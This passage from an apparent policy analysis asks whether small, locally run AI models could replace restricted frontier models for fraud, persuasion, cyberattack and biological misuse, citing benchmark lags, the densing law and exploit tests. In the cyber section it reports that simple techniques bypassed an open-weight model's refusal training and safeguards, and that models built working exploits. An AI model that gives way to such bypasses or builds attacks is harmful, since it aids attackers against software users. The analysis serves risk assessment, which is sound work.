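These limits mainly restrict how many subjects a model can cover. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks, a 100,000-word textbook contains at most about 70,000 bits, less than a thousandth of one percent of what a model with 8 billion parameters can hold. A small model can't cover everything, but it can hold plenty of information about one dangerous subject if its developer, or someone who fine-tunes it later, trains it on enough material.

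*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models with 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of correct answers by roughly the same number of points. Returns diminish because the remaining facts are increasingly rare. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did.

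Li also checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 models with known release dates, the gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had become as compressible as other abilities, the gain would have been about 1.3 points. Many of the questions concern founding years and little-known researchers, so the test provides little direct information about dangerous technical knowledge. But it is good evidence that better training methods have not removed the limit on how many facts a small model can remember.

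### What search tools make up for

A small model connected to a search engine doesn't need to store every fact. Li cites earlier work in which models were unreliable when recalling less popular facts from memory, but looking them up worked. A search tool can remove most of a large model's advantage on ordinary questions with published answers.

Search helps less when neither the user nor the model can identify what to look for. An expert who reads about a failed experiment may recognise the cause from a case seen years earlier in another field, and a model with more stored knowledge can make more such connections without being prompted. Search also can't find what nobody has published, and a model needs enough stored knowledge to tell a good source from a bad one.

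Searching also restores a little oversight, because a model on a laptop sends its queries to a search company, which can log them. The company sees only the queries, not the rest of the conversation. A user can avoid this logging by downloading a collection of documents first and letting the model search that.

### Why reasoning fits into fewer parameters

A model can reuse a method on any number of problems, while a fact helps only with the questions that depend on it. For example, a model that has learned to solve quadratic equations needs no extra parameters for each new equation. Writing out its reasoning also lets a small model use more computation on an answer by generating more tokens, which partly makes up for doing less computation per token.

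DeepSeek's distilled students show how much training can add without any change in size. The research group Epoch AI has collected scores for models that fit on a consumer graphics card. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2.5 32B, from September 2024, scored 47%. Four months later, DeepSeek's student, built on a Qwen model of the same size, scored 62%. On MMLU-Pro, which covers a wider range of subjects, the difference was only 4 points, 70% against 74%. In May 2025, a DeepSeek student with 8 billion parameters scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond.

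Longer answers account for some of the gain. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B scored 5 points lower on its general index when it didn't reason at length, but used only a quarter as many tokens. The longer reasoning is often worthwhile on a home computer, because the extra tokens require little more than time and electricity.

### Small errors over fifty steps

Agents carry out tasks with many steps, and a small difference in reliability per step can become a large one by the end. If a task has *n* steps, every step must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, the chance of finishing is

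$$P = p^n$$

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

These two models would score 4 percentage points apart on a test of single steps, but over 50 steps the better one succeeds about eight times as often. It has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, while the other has an even chance of completing one of only 13 or 14.

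The formula understates how well agents do when they notice and fix their mistakes. If the 95% model detects and repairs four out of five of its errors, its effective reliability rises to 99% and the gap disappears. Meta used on-policy distillation to train Muse Glimmer to recover from errors in this way. A person who checks the work can have the same effect, but this takes time and some expertise.

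Repeated attempts also help. Twelve independent tries with the 95% model give about a 62% chance of at least one success, roughly what the 99% model achieves in one. Attempts by the same model are rarely independent, though, because a model that gets a step wrong once will often get it wrong again. Someone running a local model pays no fee for extra tries. Retrying works when failure is harmless and success is easy to recognise, as when an attacker tests an exploit on a private copy of a program. It works badly when each failure alerts the victim or wastes scarce materials.

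### The lag on a consumer graphics card

Epoch AI has most directly measured how far the capabilities of models that people can run at home lag behind those of frontier models. It calculated the largest model that would fit on the best gaming graphics card of the time, with each parameter stored in about 4 bits and memory left for the text being processed. The limit was 28 billion parameters for a card with 24 GB of memory and 40 billion for a newer 32 GB card, which costs under $2,500. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best scores of frontier models and another to the best scores of models within the limit, and took the average distance between the lines, in months, as the lag.

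| Measure | What it compares | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Answers to difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score that includes the two tests above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | People's preferences between models' replies | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B nearly matched it about seven months later, scoring 74% in July 2025.

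Epoch AI's choice of hardware limit biases its estimate of the gap in both directions. Many of the leading models in the comparison had 31 to 33 billion parameters, slightly too many to count as small here. Epoch AI also assumed that the card handles only about 8,000 tokens of text at once, while reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output. By the same memory formula, that much text would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on the newer card. On the other hand, Epoch AI excluded heavier compression and methods that keep part of a model outside the card's memory. It expects that allowing them would modestly reduce the gap, with some loss of speed or quality.

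Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, but later figures suggest that the lag on general benchmarks has not grown much. Since January 2026, open-weight models of any size have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the lag on 3 December at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo. Those are large models, but small ones were not far behind them in August, when Willison (2026) reported that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below GLM-5.2, a model about 28 times its size that had come out two months earlier. Adding those two months to the four-month average puts small models roughly half a year behind closed ones. This estimate is rough because it combines two indexes and relies on one unusually strong small model.

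### Do benchmarks flatter small models?

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Developers can do this without cheating, because benchmarks use short problems with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to generate for training. The resulting skill may not carry over to customers' messy requests. Test questions can also leak into the training data, which raises the score without improving the model.

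Epoch AI's results fit this objection. The longest lag, 12.4 months, came from LM Arena, where people write their own prompts, so there is no fixed list of questions to train on. But people can prefer a reply for its style, and small models were also improving faster than frontier models on this measure, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80. Tests whose questions stay private would give a better estimate.

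Gaps in what benchmarks cover may matter more than tuning. GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro consist of separate multiple-choice questions, so neither tests whether a model can work through 50 steps unaided. They also contain few questions as obscure as Li's hardest ones. A small model can match last year's frontier models on both tests and still be well behind them in rare knowledge and long tasks.

### The densing law

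Another approach asks how quickly the number of parameters needed for a given ability falls. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{N}$$

where *N* is its actual number of parameters and *N̂* is the number that a model from a fixed reference series would need to get the same score. A density of 2 means that the model performs like a reference model twice its size.

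To find *N̂*, the researchers trained six small reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve relating size to prediction error. They fitted a second curve relating prediction error to benchmark scores, using stronger models because the smallest ones did little better than guessing. Reading the two curves backwards converts any score into an equivalent size. The researchers applied this method to 29 open base models (models with only pre-training) and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density available doubled about every 95 days. The published version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

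If the trend holds, the time before a small model with *N*₂ parameters can match a large one with *N*₁ is

$$\text{months} = 3.5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{N_1}{N_2}\right)$$

Going from a trillion parameters to 30 billion takes about five halvings, or 18 months. For GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.8 27B, the formula predicts a gap of nearly 17 months, but the smaller model came within a point of the larger one on the index after two months. This is partly because the law describes the densest models, and the largest models are often not among them. Xiao and colleagues note that Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, was among the best open models of its time but not the densest, because developers can rarely afford to optimise the training of such a large model. Tuning for benchmarks may explain some of the remaining difference. The law is therefore more useful as evidence of a fast trend than for predicting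 when a particular model will be matched.

The law also has weaknesses as a measurement. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers included test-like material in pre-training, which inflates density, and that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks. Their team also develops MiniCPM, a family of small models that includes some of the densest in the study. Li's results suggest that the law doesn't apply to rare facts.

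Xiao and colleagues also examined models made by pruning or distillation. Most were less dense than their originals, and only Gemma 2 9B was denser. This finding is not directly comparable with the success of DeepSeek's students, though the two seem to conflict. Xiao and colleagues looked at base models, and suspect that the developers had not trained them for long enough after shrinking them. DeepSeek kept its students at their original size and taught them to reason at length.

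### Who reaches an ability first

Pilz and colleagues illustrate their access effect (a given ability gets cheaper to reach) and performance effect (a given budget buys a better model) with an imaginary "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes a fixed level. Three groups spend different but constant amounts on training:

| Time | Large developers | Smaller companies | Individuals |
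|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below X | Below X | Below X |
| 1 | Reach X | Below X | Below X |
| 2 | Beyond X | Reach X | Below X |
| 3 | Further beyond X | Beyond X | Reach X |

By time 3 everyone has Capability X, although the large developers never lost their lead.

In reality, large developers keep increasing their spending, which widens their lead but doesn't stop others from reaching Capability X. They also keep many technical discoveries secret, which could slow others down. But the simple version of the model assumes that people can use only what they train themselves. Once a developer publishes a small AI model with Capability X, individuals can skip the cost of training and go straight to time 3. The order can also change for some dangers, since Pilz and colleagues note that a specialised biological model may need little training compute.

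Individuals may not need new hardware to run more capable models. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best open-weight model that would run on a laptop with 128 GB of memory scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. However, few people own such a laptop, and these models are too large to count as small.

### A relative claim and an absolute danger

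Most harms require some absolute level of ability, which a small model may reach even while it trails the frontier. In July 2025, EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, 13 points behind xAI's new Grok 4 at 87%. Seven months earlier, 74% would have almost exactly matched the leading score.

The counter-argument holds for a given harm only during the lag, so an error in measuring the lag changes how long it holds. If benchmarks overstate small models' abilities and the real lag is 18 months instead of 7, defenders have 11 more months to prepare, but small models still reach the level needed to cause the harm unless progress stops.

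Epoch AI similarly concludes that a developer would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability, and has to keep improving its models or offer something else. A government that wants to keep a fixed level of ability from most people has the same difficulty, but can't respond by moving on to a better product.

The strong form of the counter-argument, that small models can't cause serious harm, therefore stops being true for each harm in turn. The milder form is only a comparison with frontier models, so it can remain true as long as the frontier model would allow much more harm.

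But for some harms, extra ability eventually stops helping. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling and give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and has had little room to improve since. Once a small model can do everything a harmful task requires, *H_S* equals *H_F* in the earlier inequality. If every misuser who loses access then moves to an unmonitored small model, the 90% threshold from the earlier example no longer applies, and the restriction increases total harm whenever the frontier model's safeguards were preventing any harm.

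The lag also depends on the harm. Small models on laptops could do a task that needs only a well-known method and a few steps of reasoning within the six to twelve months that Epoch AI measured. They will be able to do a task that needs both obscure facts and long unsupervised work only when they can manage both, with whatever search tools and human help are available.

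## What small models can do in fraud, persuasion, cyberattack and biology

Small models trail the frontier by roughly six to twelve months on general benchmarks, but a fraudster or hacker only needs a model that is good at particular tasks. The argument's fourth premise, that small models can still do serious harm, is therefore easier to test one kind of harm at a time. The evidence is strongest for fake voices and images, which small specialised models have produced for years, and weakest for biology.

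### Campaigns that fit on one chip

*Small models, big threats*, by Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND, makes a broad case for the premise. Puri downloaded test results for more than 5,000 open language models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. Puri then took the models that had passed a given average score by a given date and calculated the 25th percentile of their sizes (a quarter of the models were smaller than this). For an average score of 35%, this size fell about tenfold in a year.

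The densing law's doubling time of 3.5 months equals a nearly elevenfold increase a year, so the two estimates agree well. But both depend on public benchmarks that developers can train for, a weakness Puri acknowledges. The 35% score was also middling on a leaderboard where the best model reached 52%.

Puri also estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, basing the scale of each campaign on historical cases. Puri divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured the computation needed to generate each piece with models under 30 billion parameters. Varying uncertain quantities, such as post length, gave a range of estimates. Much of the range for every campaign fell within the capacity of one NVIDIA V100, an older data-centre chip, or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip. Ten V100s, which cost a few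 thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

A rough calculation for one of the cases shows that hardware is no obstacle. According to Puri, a network of automated accounts published 50,000 to 100,000 posts about Brexit. At 50 tokens each, 100,000 posts come to 5 million tokens. A laptop would need about 56 hours to generate them at 25 tokens a second, the maximum calculated earlier for a model with 8 billion parameters. Creating accounts that the platform doesn't delete and getting people to read the posts would be harder. The number of posts is also little evidence of how many votes they changed.

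Nobody ran these campaigns, even against simulated victims. The estimates assume that a small model's output is good enough to deceive or persuade people, which Puri concedes is not yet fully proven for models under 30 billion parameters. Experiments with human participants have tested part of that assumption.

### Political persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages about ten US political issues, or three messages per issue from each model. They tested the messages in a randomised survey experiment with 25,982 participants, and published the final version in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. The models ranged from about 70 million parameters to the frontier models of the time. Persuasiveness followed roughly this pattern, where *N* is the number of parameters and *a* and *b* are constants:

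$$\text{persuasive effect} \approx a + b \log_{10} N$$

Under this formula, going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion adds only as much persuasiveness as going from 70 billion to 700 billion. Each tenfold increase added little, and frontier models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or less. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. A small model from 2026 should be able to do both in a short message. According to Puri, models with as few as 7 billion parameters did better in this study than a human comparison group.

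Testing a single message doesn't measure how well a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by much of the same team, studied conversations between 19 models and 76,977 participants on 707 political issues. A tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 percentage points to the shift in people's opinions, while training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, such training could let a smaller open model match or outperform a much larger frontier model. In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

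Small models do have some disadvantages. The survey describes another experiment in which the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was worse than larger ones at becoming more or less persuasive when asked. A propagandist might have to fine-tune a small model to get what a frontier model would do with just an instruction. Fine-tuning takes some skill, but once one person has done it, others can download the result.

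Persuasion is therefore close to the case in which *H_S* equals *H_F* in the earlier inequality, so a propagandist who loses access to a frontier model gives up little by switching to a small one. The absolute size of the harm is much less certain, because people in a survey experiment read the message in front of them, whereas most people on social media would scroll past it.

The evidence on small models' phishing ability is indirect. Puri cites one study in which Claude 3.5 wrote targeted phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts, and another in which it changed people's beliefs more than humans with a financial incentive did. Several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which replies people prefer. Their higher rank makes it plausible that they are as good at phishing, but the ranking doesn't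 measure that skill.

### Cloned voices, fake faces and sexual images

Many fake voices and pictures come from specialised models that are far smaller than any useful chatbot. Puri cites an experiment with faces from StyleGAN2, an image model with under a billion parameters. Participants identified the fakes about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Listeners did about as well with synthetic speech from a collection that includes output from MelGAN, which has fewer than 10 million parameters and takes up less than 20 MB at 16 bits per parameter.

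These experiments reproduce only parts of a fraud. StyleGAN2 generates faces of people who don't exist, which helps someone create a fake profile but not impersonate a real person, such as a company's finance director. MelGAN performs only the last stage of speech synthesis, turning a description of the sound into audio, so cloning a voice requires other components too. But the listeners in the experiments knew that half the recordings were fake, and a person called by a fraudster has no such warning.

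It is harder to say how much actual fraud involves such models. The FBI recorded $2.9 billion in losses from business email scams in 2023, and Puri reports that it named generative AI as a key driver. But business email fraud is older than generative AI, and the total doesn't separate the cases in which criminals used it. In a survey by the security company McAfee, 25% of US adults said that they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. That wording can make a rare event look common. If each respondent was thinking of 20 acquaintances as well as themselves, a quarter would say yes even if only about 1.4% of people had met such a scam:

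$$1 - (1 - 0.014)^{21} \approx 0.25$$

The evidence is better for sexual imagery, because investigators have sometimes identified the software. DeepNude, an app released in 2019, turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Puri traces it to a variant of pix2pix, a lightweight image model, and reports that copies still circulate and contribute to sexual extortion. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The count doesn't show which models offenders used, and the rise partly reflects better video models of every size. In 2023 the charity warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and generate images offline, where nobody could detect it.

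These harms support the fourth premise more firmly than any others, but they add little support to the argument as a whole. The makers of DeepNude had not been displaced from a restricted frontier chatbot, since none existed in 2019. Displacement would matter more if strict filters on hosted image services led their users to switch to local models.

### Finding a flaw in given code

Researchers have compared models of different sizes most closely on cyberattacks. The comparisons began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated attacks on its own. A prominent demonstration of its abilities involved a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers.

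In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the relevant FreeBSD function to eight cheaper models and asked each to assess its security. All eight found the flaw. Fort is chief scientist at AISLE, which sells AI systems for finding vulnerabilities and has a commercial interest in showing that the system around a model matters more than the model. Fort uses "small" loosely, often referring to active rather than total parameters. Of the eight, only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b has a stated total size under 30 billion parameters. Two others are slightly over that size, and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion.

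After a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a flaw in the repaired version, Fort tested several models three times on both versions. The table gives the results for models with a stated size.

| Model | Total parameters | Found the flaw in the original | Recognised the repaired code as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
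| GPT-OSS-120b | 120 billion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20b located the error and correctly calculated how much space the faulty code had left, though a program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would get the same result in this table. On a separate exercise with harmless code that looks dangerous, it gave the right answer where many frontier models failed. Fort notes that this exercise was almost certainly in the training data of large models. GPT-OSS-20b missed a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system, which GPT-OSS-120b explained in full.

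False alarms matter more as the amount of code grows. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but also flags 30% of the sound functions produces 3,007 reports, and only one in 300 is real. If it flags 1% of the sound functions, one report in 11 is real. Attackers and defenders can both discard many false reports by using automatic tests to check whether a suspected flaw makes the program fail.

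*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the more basic objection that these models found the flaws only because the researchers had told them where to look and added hints. This is largely correct. Fort isolated the function and explained which of its inputs came from the network, while Mythos Preview had to find the function among a very large number of others. Fort acknowledges that the experiments don't show open models finding and exploiting the flaw unaided.

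Fort answers that ordinary software can do the narrowing by passing a cheap model one piece of code at a time. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a test of such a scanner with six models, which had to catch known flaws without flagging repaired code. AISLE found some very small open models "surprisingly good at this", although one of them couldn't reliably follow a simple instruction on how to format its answer. If this result holds up, a small model can do much of the searching. But AISLE's engineers built their own expertise into the scanner, and an attacker without similar knowledge would have to get a scanner from someone else.

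When developers publish a security fix, they narrow the search for the flaw because the changed lines point to it, and users remain exposed until they install the update. The objection about being shown the code is much weaker here. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. However, GLM-5.3 is a very large model, and turning a known flaw into a working attack is a different skill from spotting it.

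Small models can also specialise in defensive work. According to AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, IBM's CyberPal 2.0 models, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, matched or beat frontier models on security benchmarks. The 20-billion-parameter version came first at matching bug reports to the right type of weakness, and the 4-billion-parameter version came second. Fine-tuned small models generally do well at classification tasks like this, and their success gives little indication of whether they could carry out an attack.

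### Building a working attack

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something its victim doesn't want, such as taking control of a machine. Building one usually takes many steps that depend on each other, and model size still seems to matter for this. Anthropic published results from ExploitBench, a set of 41 test environments based on known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any further progress towards an exploit. In Fort's tests, several open models reasoned sensibly about how an attack on FreeBSD could work, but GPT-OSS-20b invented some system functions that don't exist. None of them found the solution that Mythos Preview had used for the hardest part. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes Fort's work and a second replication, neither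 of which settles whether Mythos has an advantage in building exploits.

That advantage over large open-weight models didn't last long. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had launched in August. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That difference could easily be luck. Simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

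Z.ai had tried to limit misuse by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks, according to a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded parameters, and Fasano and colleagues found it easy to bypass.

GLM-5.3 was further behind on longer attacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, saw the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model four months older on narrow security tasks and one seven months older on long simulated intrusions. This fits the earlier formula *P*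 = *pⁿ*, since small differences in reliability compound over many steps.

None of this is direct evidence about small models. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, with about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). That is more than 20 times the limit for a small model. A lighter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, is more relevant. Anthropic found that Flash assembled a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, according to Le Fil IA (2026), a French news site that uses AI agents to write its summaries, but the low price doesn't establish that the model would fit on a laptop.

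Estimates of when a small model will catch up with GLM-5.3 differ by more than a year. Qwen 3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on a general index after two months, and at that pace a small model could match GLM-5.3 by October 2026. By the densing law's formula, shrinking a model from 700 billion parameters to 30 billion without losing capability takes about 16 months, which would put the date at December 2027. Exploit building depends on long chains of steps, which is a reason to expect a date later in this range, but targeted training could bring it forward. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments, and other developers could train a small model the same way.

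Tests also don't establish how much damage attackers will do. Blanco reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its parameters became available. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some reassurance, but victims can rarely tell which model an attacker ran privately, and a month is a short time to plan, carry out and discover a serious attack.

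### General models and biological weapons

In biology, general chat models differ from specialised models that work directly with biological sequences. A chat model can explain published work, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. The main worry is that it could give expert help to someone with limited training.

Most published judgements concern very large models. In 2026, Anthropic treated its restricted Mythos 5 as able to help with the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel ones, though much less clearly than earlier models had. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading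 closed models on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the tasks in either field that could assist misuse. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than US models did. A lack of refusals is worrying only to the extent that the answers are useful, and SaferAI's comparison of abilities is better evidence of usefulness than the refusal results are.

Small models are weak on rare facts, and solving unusual laboratory problems often depends on such facts. Fine-tuning on one subject or adding a search tool can make up for much of this weakness. Developers can reduce the risk by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but this works better against a user who only asks questions than against one who has the material and can fine-tune the model on it.

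Laboratory experiments suggest that good answers from AI models don't easily turn into practical success. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to virology. One group could use frontier chat models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could also have missed a fairly large benefit.

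The trial included no small models, but it offers some evidence about them. With a lag of six to twelve months, small models should by about mid-2026 have matched the general ability of the frontier models that the novices used. If those frontier models gave beginners little help in the laboratory, a small model with similar scores probably gives little more. The best small models of December 2026 are probably more capable, so the trial is a less certain guide to them. The comparison is also weaker for rare knowledge, where small models lag further, and it doesn't cover users who already have training.

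A would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and a place to work, and has to produce, store and release an agent without an accident or discovery. Puri points out that even someone with a model that could design a virus would still need a laboratory. These barriers apply equally to users of frontier and small models, so they lower the absolute risk from both but don't support either side of the argument about displacement.

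### Models of DNA and proteins

A specialised biological model learns from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. It can predict the effect of a mutation or propose a new sequence. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its versions include one with 7 billion parameters and one with 40 billion. The 7-billion-parameter version counts as a small model, yet most frontier chatbots weren't built to produce the kind of output it does.

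General rankings of size and ability are a poor guide to how dangerous biological models are. These models don't need parameters for history, law or programming, so even a fairly small one can be very capable in its field. They may also need relatively little training compute, which is why some laws and proposals set a separate threshold for them.

In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded that AI tools could design simple biological molecules but could not yet design a new self-replicating virus from scratch. Six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that Evo models had generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked in laboratory tests. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers started from a well-studied virus with a very small genome. Designing a virus that infects people would be harder,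 because such viruses are often more complex and are much harder to test safely. Still, the result shows how quickly an expert assessment of these tools can become outdated.

To reduce the risk of misuse, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and the model performs poorly on them as a result. Because its parameters are public, someone with suitable data and skills could train it further. Misuse therefore takes more expertise than it would if the viruses had been included, but it is still possible.

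Small specialised biology models weaken the broad claim that small models are less dangerous because they are less capable, but they are also poor substitutes for a frontier chatbot. A novice who loses access to a chatbot can't do much with a model that returns strings of DNA letters, and a trained biologist who wants such a model has a reason to use it whether or not chatbots become more restricted. The two kinds of model may be most dangerous together, if a frontier agent can operate the specialised model and interpret its output for someone who could not. In that case, limiting frontier models would also reduce the risk from small biological ones.

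### The evidence by kind of harm

The table lists the smallest models for which the evidence above supports each ability. Smaller models may have the same abilities without a published test. The last column will change as small models improve.

| Kind of harm | Smallest model with evidence | Strength of the evidence | What still needs a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | About 7 billion parameters | Strong in survey experiments, weak for real campaigns | Little, if someone has trained the small model to persuade |
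| Phishing emails | Under 32 billion, judging by a general ranking | Indirect | Uncertain without a direct test |
| Fake voices and faces | Under 10 million for a voice component, under 1 billion for faces | Good that people mistake them for real, weak on their share of fraud | Nothing for the basic fake |
| Sexual imagery | A lightweight image model from 2019 | Strong, because people have used it for abuse | Nothing for still images |
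| Finding software flaws | 20 billion | Moderate: known flaws, selected code, many false alarms | Searching a large program without a specialised scanner |
| Building exploits | About 700 billion, not a small model | Strong for GLM-5.3, indirect for anything smaller | Most of the work, unless the attacker can run a large open-weight model |
| Attacks with several stages | About 700 billion, not a small model | Moderate: 3 of 13 simulations | Reliable completion without human help |
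| Biological advice | 744 billion, not a small model | Limited, with little sign of practical benefit to novices in 2025 | Probably rare knowledge and long problem-solving |
| Designing biological sequences | About 7 billion, specialised | Strong for viruses that infect bacteria, weak for human pathogens | Possibly guidance for users without training |

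## Threshold quantities in chemical safety rules and the sites below them

Many chemical safety rules apply once a site holds a set amount of a dangerous substance. This gives companies a reason to stay below that amount, much as strict limits on frontier models might give developers and users a reason to choose smaller ones. Chemical safety rules have existed for decades, so their side effects are easier to study than those of limits on AI. There is good evidence that some companies do stay below the thresholds, but little on whether this causes more accidents.

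### Removing a hazard instead of guarding it

In 1974, a cloud of flammable vapour escaped from a chemical works at Flixborough in England and exploded, killing 28 people. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, argued afterwards that the industry spent too much effort guarding large stocks of dangerous material and too little asking whether it needed them. His 1978 article on the subject was titled "What you don't have, can't leak".

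This approach became known as inherent safety. Engineers can keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it in a milder form (diluted or chilled, for example), or simplify the plant so that mistakes are harder to make. Alarms, relief valves and trained operators can all fail, so avoiding the need for a storage tank is safer than relying on them to prevent a leak. The standard example is the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where methyl isocyanate leaked from a pesticide plant and killed thousands of people. The plant made this chemical only to use it in a later step, so a large stock was convenient but not essential.

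Regulators have mostly asked companies to consider inherent safety, without requiring them to adopt it. After several chemical disasters, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule requiring paper, petroleum and chemical manufacturers with the most strictly regulated processes to study safer technologies and judge whether they were practicable (EPA, 2017). EPA estimated that these studies would cost $70 million a year, more than half the cost of the whole rule. It repealed the requirement in 2019, brought back a version in 2024, and proposed changing that version in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026).

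### The thresholds in the United States and the EU

A threshold quantity encourages inherent safety more crudely, because a site that holds less than the threshold avoids most of the duties. In 1990, Congress told two agencies to write such rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard, which protects workers, requires a management system with 14 elements, including written safety information and employee participation. EPA's Risk Management Program, which protects the surrounding community, requires a site to assess how far a release could spread, take steps to prevent one, prepare for emergencies and file a plan.

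The EU's Seveso III Directive, named after an Italian town contaminated by a dioxin release in 1976, sets two threshold quantities for most substances. A lower-tier site must notify the authorities and have a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier site must also write a detailed safety report and an internal emergency plan.

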